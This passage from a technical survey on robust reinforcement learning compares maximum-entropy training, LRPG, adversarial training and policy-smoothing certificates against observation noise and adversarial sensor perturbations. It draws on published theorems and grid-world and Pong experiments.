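The logarithm heavily penalises very low rewards, and the entropy term favours states whose next state is already hard to predict. Computing the entropy term requires knowing the dynamics, but the designer can drop it if the environment is equally random everywhere. The adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy over the run, so a larger $\alpha$ protects against larger changes. The adversary can spread that budget across many transitions or concentrate it on a few that the policy relies on. However, the guarantee covers $R$, not the reward used in training, and the set of permitted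 changes differs from those usually considered in robust control.

Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms with SAC and with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. When pushing a puck to a goal, the TD3 policy always took the same route and almost always hit a new obstacle placed there. The SAC policy used many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, only SAC still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither succeeded beyond that. When they knocked the puck aside mid-run, only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood the bigger knocks.

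None of these theorems covers false observations. In the left-or-right problem with $\alpha=1$, the maximum-entropy policy goes to the observed side with probability 0.554, waits with probability 0.371 and goes to the wrong side with probability 0.075. Its clean return is 0.70, the same as that of the mixture with tolerance 0.3. At an error rate of 0.05 its return is 0.65, against 0.675 for the mixture, and an adversary can reduce it to −0.26, against 0.2 for the mixture. Both methods move the policy toward a constant one, but the constant policy that maximum entropy favors takes all three actions equally often and earns only 0.2. The penalty in LRPG is zero for every constant policy, so the choice among them depends only on the return, which is highest for waiting.

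Even so, there is some evidence that entropy helps against noisy sensors. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) found that it made policies more robust to Gaussian observation noise in chaotic systems. They observed an association between this effect and measures of the learned policy's complexity, which does not guarantee robustness to unknown noise kernels.

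### Reacting to inferred disturbances

A near-constant policy never discovers that a sensor is wired backwards, however often it turns out to be wrong. An agent that learns from outcomes while in use could. Ghai, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Online Nonstochastic Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, follow this idea for disturbances that push the state itself:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the action, $f$ gives the normal dynamics and $w_t$ is a bounded disturbance that may follow any pattern, even one an opponent chooses. The agent adds a correction to the action of an ordinary policy, based on the last $h$ disturbances:

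$$u_t=\pi_{\text{base}}(x_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{h}M_i\,\hat w_{t-i}$$

The matrices $M_i$ determine how strongly the agent reacts to each one. After each action, the agent updates the matrices using the cost it just incurred and the small random variations it added to its recent actions.

The agent does not observe $w_t$ directly, so Ghai and colleagues give three ways to compute a substitute $\hat w_t$. The simplest runs a simulator from the current state and subtracts the predicted next state from the actual one, so any error in the prediction carries over to the estimate. For example, if the simulator predicts that a cart will be at 1.00 m and the cart ends up at 1.03 m, the inferred disturbance is 0.03 m.

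The other two ways need no simulator. One learns to predict several quantities, such as the future values of each coordinate of the state, and treats the prediction errors as the disturbance. The other uses the error in the predicted cost, together with the random variation in the action, to estimate how the disturbance changed the action's effect. It is the easiest to add to an existing policy, but its estimates are very noisy.

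Ghai and colleagues judge the method by regret in hindsight, which is a different quantity from robustness regret. It keeps the disturbances that actually occurred and compares the agent's total cost with that of the best fixed matrices $M_i$, chosen after the fact. For linear dynamics and convex costs, they prove that over $n$ steps this regret grows no faster than

$$d_u\,n^{3/4}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where $d_u$ is the number of control inputs. The number of state variables does not appear, an improvement on earlier bounds for the same problem. The average regret per step shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. A small regret also does not imply a small cost, because a disturbance may be so severe that even the best matrices do badly.

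For nonlinear systems, the evidence is experimental and mixed. Ghai and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the state of a simulated hopper, walker and four-legged robot, and compared their method with DDPG, the algorithm that supplied its base policy. The versions that used simulator differences or multiple predictions generally did well, while the version that used the estimate from cost errors generally did not help. Both the method and DDPG trained with the noise present, so the results cover only how well the agent copes with noise it met in training.

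The approach also depends on accurate observations. If the cart is at 1.00 m but its sensor reports 1.03 m, the agent infers a push that never happened and corrects for it.

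## What each approach can guarantee

Work on robust reinforcement learning uses the word "guarantee" for four different claims:

1. Training converges, at best to the policy that maximises the training objective.
2. The trained policy is near-optimal on the clean problem, so its nominal performance is within a known distance of the best possible.
3. The loss of return is bounded for a whole class of disturbances.
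4. One particular trained policy has a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on its return under every disturbance of a stated kind.

A single policy may not be easy to learn, optimal without noise and robust to noise all at once. In the left-or-right problem, following the observation is easy to learn and optimal without noise, but it is fragile when noise is present. Waiting is immune to noise but gives up 0.4 of the return available without noise.

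| Training method | Converges | Near-optimal without noise | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed noise | To a local optimum | No | For noise close to the assumed kind |
| Adversary | To the best policy, in some tabular problems | No | Within the budget, if training finds the true worst case |
| Penalty on changes of action | To a local optimum | Within a limit set by the penalty's weight, if training finds the best penalised policy | Within the budget, but loosely |
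| LRPG | In tabular problems, with a gap in the proof | Within the tolerance | For any observation noise, but loosely |

None of these methods produces a certificate. A designer has to compute one afterwards for the finished policy.

### Convergence with an adversary

Policy gradient provably finds the best policy in ordinary tabular problems. Jarne Ornia and colleagues motivate LRPG by claiming that such guarantees "vanish under regularization and adversarial approaches", which is wrong as a general statement.

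Counterexamples come from robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities $p$ from a permitted set and the agent observes the true state. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) solves them with two nested loops. In round $t$, the inner loop looks for transition probabilities $p_t$ that bring the return within $\epsilon_t$ of its lowest possible value. The outer loop then improves the policy against them by one gradient step:

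$$\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_t+\alpha_t\nabla_\pi J(\pi_t,p_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves the result to the nearest valid table of probabilities. The policy converges to the one with the highest worst-case return, even though the objective is neither convex nor concave. The proof assumes that some procedure solves the inner problem to within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$, which must fall each round to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. At $\gamma=0.99$, the tolerance must shrink a hundredfold within about 460 rounds.

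*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves global convergence for softmax policies, which turn arbitrary scores into action probabilities as neural networks do. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) replaces the nested loops with a single loop. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as many steps. Its analysis does not cover noisy gradients or function approximation, both of which are involved in training a neural network in a simulator.

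These theorems also do not cover false observations. When the agent observes the true state, it can improve its action in one state without changing what it does in the others, which is why gradient steps do not get stuck at a poor policy. Noise removes this freedom. Suppose an agent earns 1 for going left twice, 2 for going right twice and nothing otherwise, and its sensor always gives the same reading. If it goes left with probability $q$ at each step, it earns

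$$q^2+2(1-q)^2$$

Starting from $q=0.8$, gradient steps raise $q$ to 1, where the agent earns 1. It would earn 2 at $q=0$, but every path there first lowers the return. This example has no adversary, so training on noisy observations is enough to lose the global guarantee. LRPG avoids this particular problem because its agent acts on the true state throughout training.

### When alternating training fails

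The claim of Jarne Ornia and colleagues has better support in linear quadratic control. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed in 2020 that the usual method of alternately training the agent and the adversary can produce a controller that destabilises the system. This can happen when the initial controller cannot withstand the adversary, even if it is stable without one.

For example, suppose the controller shrinks a single state $x$ by 10% per step and the adversary adds a push $w$, so that $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+w_t$. At each step, the adversary's score rises by $x^2$ and falls by $50w^2$. If it pushes with $w=0.1x$, the state stops shrinking, and the score grows by $x^2-0.5x^2=0.5x^2$ per step indefinitely. The worst-case score is therefore infinite, and the agent has no finite objective to improve. A controller that halves the state at each step avoids this problem, because holding the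 state in place would take a push of $0.5x$, which lowers the adversary's score by $12.5x^2$ for a gain of only $x^2$.

A good controller exists, but adversarial training may not reach it from a bad starting point. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that a double-loop method converges to the best controller if it starts from one that withstands the adversary.

Adding a penalty interferes less with convergence. Gradient training on a smooth penalised objective still converges to a policy that no small change would improve, which is usually all that theory guarantees for a neural network. More importantly, the best policy for the penalised objective may not be the best policy for the clean problem.

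### The cost in clean return

That difference has a simple limit. Let $K(\pi)\ge0$ be the penalty and $\lambda$ its weight, and suppose that training finds the policy $\pi_\lambda$ that maximises $J-\lambda K$. This policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the best clean policy $\pi^*$, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda\big(K(\pi^*)-K(\pi_\lambda)\big)\ \le\ \lambda K(\pi^*)$$

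If the penalty is an average total variation distance, $K$ is at most 1, and the policy gives up at most $\lambda$ of its clean return. In the left-or-right problem with free flips, the penalised agent follows its observation when $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and waits when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. It gives up nothing in the first case and 0.4 in the second, both within the limit.

The same argument applies to maximum-entropy training. The entropy of a choice among $n$ actions is between 0 and $\log n$, so the best maximum-entropy policy in a one-step problem loses at most $\alpha\log n$ in expected reward. With three actions and $\alpha=1$, the limit is 1.10, and the policy in the left-or-right problem loses 0.30.

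Worst-case training sets no comparable limit on the loss of clean return. If waiting earned only 0.01 in the left-or-right problem, an agent facing free flips would still wait, because every other policy has a lower worst-case return. It would give up 0.99 of a possible clean return of 1.

LRPG's clearest advantage is that the designer can set the limit on lost return directly, as a tolerance, instead of through a weight whose effect is hard to predict. But the tolerance is relative to the return that the base algorithm reaches. If PPO stalls at half the best possible return, LRPG guarantees only a return close to that half.

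### What LRPG's theorem assumes

The convergence theorem for LRPG guarantees that, with probability 1, the algorithm converges to a policy with the lowest penalty among those within the tolerance. If the base algorithm finds only a local optimum, the guarantee covers only policies near that optimum. The theorem assumes that the base algorithm converges when used alone, that the design kernel has no fixed points except constant policies, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. A robot in a grid that always turns on the spot violates this last assumption, but a policy that gives every action some probability avoids that case.

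The first half of the proof covers only the penalty and treats the policy as a table. Each update moves the row for state $x$ part of the way toward the row for a sampled false state $y$, so on average the row moves toward the disturbed policy's row for $x$. Applying the noise to two policies never increases the largest difference between them, so the table converges to a fixed point by a standard theorem on such averaging.

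This argument does not extend to neural networks, where a change meant for one state also changes the actions in others. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the update is not the true gradient of the penalty. It ignores how changing the policy affects both the row for $y$ and how often the agent visits each state. They tested LRPG with A2C and PPO on grid tasks, some of them only partly observable, so their experiments support the method in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

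The second half combines the penalty with the return, and it has a gap even for tables. It relies on both objectives being invex, which means that every point with zero slope is a global optimum. It then states that any linear combination of invex functions is also invex, and this is false. The functions

$$\log\big(1+(z-5)^2\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\log\big(1+(z+5)^2\big)$$

each have a single point of zero slope, which is their minimum. Their sum also has zero slope at $z=0$, where it equals about 6.5, although it is only about 4.6 at $z=5$. The proof therefore does not show that LRPG reaches the lowest penalty within the tolerance.

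For the combination step, Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a lexicographic method inherits the convergence of its base algorithm. But the theorem assumes objectives of the same form, such as two rewards, and LRPG's penalty is not a reward. The conditions on the base algorithm are also strict. For A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum if the states are finite and the value estimate is linear in a set of independent features. For PPO with two-layer networks, they prove that the algorithm gets close to a global optimum, and the remaining gap closes only as the networks become infinitely wide. This result applies to a version of PPO that penalises large updates instead of clipping them.

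### Small changes of action and large losses

LRPG seeks policies within a small total variation distance $a$ of a constant policy. The return-gap bound of Andam and colleagues limits the loss of such a policy to $4a\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ under any observation noise. With $a=0.01$, rewards between −1 and 1, and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 400, which is twice the largest possible loss. It falls to 4 out of a possible 20 when $\gamma=0.9$, and to 0.04 in a one-step problem.

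One might blame a crude proof, but in long problems a nearly constant policy can really lose most of its return. Consider a robot on a ledge that earns 1 at each step while it stays on and −1 at each step from the moment it steps off. At its true position it never steps off. At another position, which it never visits, its policy steps off with probability 0.02. Both rows are within 0.01 of a constant policy that steps off with probability 0.01. If the sensor always reports the other position, the robot steps off with probability 0.02 at every step, and its return is

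$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\big(2\times0.98^{t+1}-1\big)\approx-34$$

Without noise it earns 100, so it loses 134. A small probability of a fatal action, repeated many times, is enough.

LRPG does not guarantee any particular value of $a$, because how close a policy can get to constant depends on the task and the tolerance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove only that a policy within $a$ of the constant policies is also within $a$ of the fixed points of the true kernel. This result is correct, but it concerns the policy's actions, not its returns.

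Training under an assumed kernel gives a similar bound. If every row of the true kernel is within total variation distance $d$ of the assumed one, the policy's true return differs from the return predicted under the assumed kernel by at most $2\max|R|\,d/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\max|R|=1$, misjudging an error rate by 0.001 allows a difference of up to 20.

### A certificate from random noise

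A bound that holds for every policy has to allow for the worst possible task, while a certificate for one trained policy can use results from running it in its own environment. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy acts on it, and use this noise to prove a limit on what an adversary can do.

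The adversary may change every observation and may base each change on everything that has happened so far. It has one budget $B$ for the whole run. If $\epsilon_t$ is its change at step $t$, then

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

It can therefore save its budget for the steps that matter, such as the moment the ball reaches the paddle in Pong. Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy policy succeeds when nobody attacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

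$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Success without attack | $B=0.5\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

The noise helps because it hides the attack. If the policy nearly always succeeded without an attack and nearly always failed under one, an observer could tell from the outcome of a run whether an adversary had interfered. But noise of size $\sigma$ limits how reliably any test can detect a total change of size $B$, even with the complete record of the run. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the accuracy of the best possible test. Judging by the outcome is one such test and can't be more accurate than the best one, so an attack can't lower the success rate further than the formula allows.

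The proof is difficult because the adversary adapts. Its later changes can depend on earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues show that the worst case is still no worse than an attack that uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation, which reduces the problem to one dimension. The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because for some tasks and policies an attack achieves it exactly.

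The left-or-right problem is one of them. The sides are −1 and +1, the noise has $\sigma=0.5$, and the agent goes right when the noisy reading is positive and left otherwise. Without an attack, it chooses correctly with probability $\Phi(2)\approx0.977$. An adversary with $B=0.5$ can move a reading of 1 to 0.5, which lowers the probability to $\Phi(1)\approx0.841$, the same as the certified value. The added noise hurts this agent, which would otherwise be right every time under the same attack. Smoothing is useful when the policy is a neural network whose weak points nobody can find by inspection.

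### How much a smoothed policy can certify

The designer estimates $p$ by running the noisy policy. Kumar and colleagues ran it 10,000 times for each estimate and used a 95% confidence level. For graded scores, they applied the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score, then combined the results into a bound on the average score.

The experiments covered four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, the video game Freeway, and a single round of Pong (about 100 steps). The two games used images of 84 by 84 pixels. In Pong and the pole task, the certified return under every possible attack was higher than an ordinary agent's return under one actual attack. The attack tested on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. The results don't show whether the certificates were too cautious for these tasks or the attack was too weak.

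Kumar and colleagues prefer to certify the whole run because certifying single steps can easily fail. An earlier method proved that the agent's action stays the same under a limited change to each observation. If that proof fails at even one step, the method gives no useful bound on the return, although the action at that step may not matter. It also cannot handle continuous actions, which include most motor commands. *CROP* (2021) offers two methods. One uses smoothing to bound the average and a chosen percentile of the whole return, and the other searches through the actions an attack could cause.

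Certificates for whole runs get weaker in longer tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that theirs did not scale to a full game of Pong. A sustained attack uses up the budget quickly too. The adversary that made the four-legged robot walk backwards could change 111 readings by up to 0.15 each at every step. Over 1,000 steps, its total budget is

$$0.15\times\sqrt{111\times1000}\approx50$$

Even if a policy succeeds in all 10,000 test runs, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is at least about 99.97%. The certified rate then falls below one half once $B$ exceeds about $3.4\sigma$. Certifying the robot against that adversary would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 15, a hundred times the largest error the adversary could add to any reading, and no robot could walk with readings that noisy. These certificates suit rare, brief interference better than a sensor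 that is slightly wrong all the time.

### Certificates that count risk

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that counts them more heavily. If $G$ is the total reward in one run, the score is

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

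with $\beta$ below zero. A policy that earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.9 and, at $\beta=-0.6$, a score of 0.868.

Their method also adds Gaussian noise to the observations. It replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger, simpler set containing every distribution of runs within some statistical distance of the unattacked one. Finding the lowest score in that set is a convex problem with two unknowns, which can be solved numerically from sampled runs. When the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to $B$, the distance is total variation, and its limit is $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$.

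Li and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the adversary changes only the first observation, which, taken literally, would exclude most attacks. Their certificates hold without this assumption, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits how far an attack spread over the whole run can change the probability of any event, which gives the same limit on the total variation distance. However, the certificates can be weaker than necessary. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and $B=\sigma$, total variation alone guarantees 52% success under attack, while the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 61% for the same attacks.

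Li and colleagues also trained policies with different amounts of risk aversion to see which gave the best certificates. In a simulated moon landing, the certified bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern was similar for balancing a pole and for deciding when to repair a machine, and it held whether or not the certified score accounted for risk. However, the results for much of the budget range they tested are weak evidence about robustness. In the landing task, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the budgets ran from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the total variation limit is already 0.95, so the certificate has to allow for an attack that changes the outcome of nearly every run.

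The repair problem explains the rise and fall. The machine wears down through ten levels, and a repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last level. Risk-averse agents repair earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change their decision. Agents that are too cautious pay for many unnecessary repairs. In the extreme case, an agent would always repair, a constant policy that is immune to observation noise but expensive.

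A designer who compares policies in this way should account for the number compared. Each of Li and colleagues' bounds holds with 99% probability, but if the designer certifies ten policies and keeps the one with the best bound, the guaranteed confidence in that bound is only 90%.

### The largest error a policy can tolerate

Kraske and colleagues' method finds how far a sensor model can drift before a finished policy loses too much return. It measures drift as the largest change allowed in each observation probability, whatever combination of them changes.

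| Task | Permitted loss of return | Largest tolerable change |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5% | 0.0031 |
| RockSample, 5 by 5 grid | 5% | 0.1413 |
| RockSample, 5 by 5 grid | 25% | 0.7063 |
| Rover | 20% | 0.2 |

In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors and must avoid the one with a tiger behind it. The penalty for a wrong choice is far larger than the reward for a right one, so a drop of a third of a percentage point in hearing accuracy can reduce the return by 5%. In RockSample, a robot decides which rocks are worth collecting, and even the worst sensor the method allows reduces the return by only 35%. The same sensor error can thus be harmless in one task and serious in another, and a bound based only on the discount factor cannot capture this difference.

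The rover chooses between a short route, which loose sand may block, and a long safe one. Nearly all of the loss comes from extra sensor errors that send the rover into the sand when the short route is blocked. When the short route is clear, these errors only send the rover the long way round.

In another test, one inspection policy was designed for equipment with 99% accurate measurements and another for equipment with 90% accurate measurements. Each let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts with the equipment it was designed for. The policy designed for the less accurate equipment tolerated larger measurement errors over most of the range, up to the point where about half of the faulty parts could pass.

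The tolerable change also depends on whether the errors can vary with the history. In a simplified rover task with a permitted loss of 10%, it was 0.1078 for errors that stay fixed during the run and 0.1006 for errors that may depend on the history. The second figure is always safe to use, since fixed errors are a special case of history-dependent ones. It is also much faster to compute, taking about 6 minutes on a 7 by 7 RockSample grid, compared with three and a half hours for fixed errors.

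To give these exact answers, the method needs a complete model with finitely many states and a policy with finite memory. It also assumes that errors never produce an observation that was impossible in the original model. This matters for a policy trained on clean observations, because if the sensor in the model is never wrong, the assumption rules out every wrong reading and the method finds that the policy tolerates any change. The designer therefore has to start from a sensor model with some errors. In the left-or-right problem, if the assumed error rate is 0.01 and the agent must earn at least 0.6, the policy of following the observation tolerates a change of at most 0.19, which raises the error rate to 0.2.

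## What happens when the disturbance is not the one trained for

A certificate holds for one kind of disturbance, but a deployed policy may encounter another. For example, a policy trained under random noise may face an adversary, or a policy trained against an adversary may face only the noise of a cheap sensor. How much protection carries over depends partly on how many readings the policy uses.

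### Random and worst-case errors in many dimensions

Suppose that a policy chooses between two actions by forming a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of $d$ readings and comparing it with a threshold. An error $\delta$ in the readings changes the sum by $w\cdot\delta$. If the error has length $\epsilon$, an adversary points it along $w$ and changes the sum by $\epsilon\|w\|$. A random error of the same length usually lies almost at right angles to $w$. The squared cosines of its angles to $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the typical change in the sum is only

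$$\frac{\epsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt d}$$

With 100 readings, random noise moves the decision about a tenth as far as the worst error of equal length.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved this relation for linear classifiers, which sort inputs into classes by weighted sums like this one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to classifiers with curved boundaries between classes and to noise that is only partly random. In its model, $m$ directions are chosen at random, and an adversary picks the worst error that uses only those directions. The shortest such error that changes the decision is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest error of any kind that does. Setting $m=1$ gives random noise, and $m=d$ gives an unrestricted adversary. If $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the adversary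 needs an error only ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see in a photograph.

The theorem requires nearly flat boundaries. At every point of the boundary, it must be possible to fit a ball on each side that touches the boundary only at that point, with a radius at least about $5d/m$ times the input's distance from the boundary. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were almost flat except at corners where several classes meet. In four tests on image classifiers, the average ratio of the two error lengths was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for every $m$ down to $d/100$.

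The walking robots in the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues follow the rule only loosely. Ant has 111 readings ($\sqrt{111} \approx 10.5$). Random noise lowered its PPO policy's return by 426 points, and the learned adversary lowered it by 6,559, 15 times as much. Walker2d has 17 readings ($\sqrt{17} \approx 4$), but the adversary did only 2.3 times as much damage as random noise. The theorem covers a single decision, but a return depends on hundreds of decisions in sequence.

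### How a long run changes the comparison

Suppose the robot on a ledge combines 100 readings into a score using weights with $\|w\|=1$. The score is 1 without noise, and the robot steps off if it falls below 0. An adversary therefore needs an error of length 1 to bring the score to 0. Random noise of length $L$ changes the score with a standard deviation of about $L/10$.

At $L=4$, a single decision goes wrong only if the noise is 2.5 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 0.6%. By that measure, the robot easily tolerates random errors four times as long as the adversary's. But if it has to stay on the ledge for 1,000 steps, with fresh noise at each, it succeeds with probability

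$$0.9938^{1000}\approx0.002$$

Half of all runs end in a fall at $L\approx3.1$, so the tenfold advantage over the adversary has shrunk to about threefold. The advantage then shrinks slowly, and over a million steps half the runs end in a fall at $L\approx2.1$.

The square-root argument fails here because a single fatal decision ends the run, and random noise can cause one at every step.

The single-step comparison understates the adversary's advantage when errors have to build up to cause a failure. Suppose each error pushes a car sideways in proportion to the change in its steering score, and the car crashes when the total push reaches some limit. Over $n$ steps, an adversary's pushes add up to $n\epsilon\|w\|$. Independent random pushes partly cancel, so their total is typically $\sqrt n\,\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt d$. The adversary's total is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{nd}$. With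 $d=100$ readings and $n=25$ steps, that factor is 50, compared with 10 for a single step.

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a racing simulator where disturbances replace some of the driver's actions. A trained adversary steered the car into a wall, while random actions barely changed its path, because causing a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction.

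Random errors can also accumulate if they persist. If a sensor's error is drawn at random once, at the start of the run, and then stays fixed, all of its pushes go the same way, and the adversary's advantage in the car example is back to $\sqrt d$. An attack can also do harm without changing at every step. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an agent that plays Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction most weakens the agent's preferred action. Attacking only every tenth frame did little damage. When they calculated a new attack every tenth frame and kept applying it to the frames in between, it did as much damage as a fresh attack on every frame.

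The boundaries between a policy's actions may not be flat either. When Kos and Song mapped the agent's actions on a two-dimensional slice around one frame, the map showed small patches. This is weak evidence because the agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities, and the map shows the most common of seven picks at each point. Where two actions are almost equally probable, such a map would look patchy even if the probabilities changed smoothly.

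### A crossed test in grid worlds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG on the noise it was trained with and on other noise. They used three small grid tasks. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and in DynamicObstacles it has to avoid moving objects. The agent observes a 7 by 7 patch of squares, each with whole-number codes for its contents, and the noise changes these codes. An error below 0.5 would rarely make one object look like another, so the noise has to be fairly large to matter.

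They trained one version of LRPG with uniform design noise, with errors up to 2 (1.5 on LavaCrossing), and another with narrower Gaussian noise. The adversarial training baseline was SA-PPO, which penalises the largest change in action that an attack within a set budget can cause. They tested every policy without noise, under each of the two kinds of noise, and under the type of adversary Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each method, they trained ten agents and reported the median agent's score over 50 runs. In the table, an asterisk marks the cells where LRPG's test noise matches its design noise.

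| Task and test | PPO | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, no noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap, uniform | 0.80 | 0.95* | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap, Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95* | 0.93 |
| LavaGap, adversary | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing, no noise | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform | 0.50 | 0.92* | 0.89 | 0.64 |
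| LavaCrossing, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92* | 0.85 |
| LavaCrossing, adversary | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform | 0.23 | 0.77* | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles, Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70* | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles, adversary | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Only the cells without an asterisk test LRPG on noise it did not train with. On LavaCrossing under uniform noise, LRPG trained with Gaussian noise scores 0.89, compared with 0.64 for SA-PPO. The version of LRPG trained with uniform noise scores 0.92, but that is a less fair comparison because it was tested on the same noise. LRPG scores higher than both PPO and SA-PPO in every cell without an asterisk where the noise is random, but its lead over SA-PPO is larger than the reported spread of SA-PPO's scores only on LavaCrossing under uniform noise.

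The width of the training noise matters more than its shape. Policies trained with the wider uniform noise lost no performance when tested under Gaussian noise, and on DynamicObstacles they outperformed the policies trained with Gaussian noise. Policies trained with the narrower Gaussian noise transferred less well to uniform noise. On DynamicObstacles, they scored 0.61 under uniform noise, compared with 0.77 for the policies trained with it.

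SA-PPO scores highest against the adversary on all three tasks, though only narrowly on DynamicObstacles. LRPG does not use an adversary in training, yet it raises PPO's score from about zero to 0.71 on LavaGap and from −0.49 to 0.51 on DynamicObstacles. It does not always bring such gains with A2C, the simpler policy-gradient algorithm. The last column shows the version of LRPG that penalises the noise disadvantage instead of changes of action, and the asterisks do not apply to it.

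| Task and test | A2C | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian | LRPG, disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, no noise | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap, uniform | 0.83 | 0.93* | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| LavaGap, Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93* | 0.93 |
| LavaGap, adversary | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LavaCrossing, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform | 0.66 | 0.78* | 0.72 | 0.76 |
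| LavaCrossing, Gaussian | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86* | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing, adversary | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DynamicObstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform | 0.27 | 0.43* | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| DynamicObstacles, Gaussian | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52* | 0.67 |
| DynamicObstacles, adversary | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.51 |

Against the adversary, LRPG clearly helps A2C only on LavaGap. On LavaCrossing, every version scores below 0.1. Under random noise, the gains are smaller than with PPO but appear in every case, and the disadvantage penalty does best on DynamicObstacles.

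The test also covers only a narrow range of unknown noise, because both kinds of random noise are independent from step to step and average zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues motivate their method with failing sensors and delayed messages, which produce lasting errors, but none of these tests includes such errors. The comparison also favors SA-PPO, because they tried three penalty weights for it and took the best result for each entry. Its column therefore may not describe a single set of policies.

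### Retraining on random or adversarial disturbances

The earliest comparisons predate both of these methods. Kos and Song trained an agent to master the clean game of Pong, then retrained it with either random noise or gradient-sign attacks on every frame. Both kinds of retraining made the agent resilient to gradient-sign attacks, including attacks larger or smaller than any it had trained on. They describe the results as preliminary and suggest that retraining on attacks may work better than retraining on noise. They tested only one game and one attack method, so a stronger attack might still have defeated both agents.

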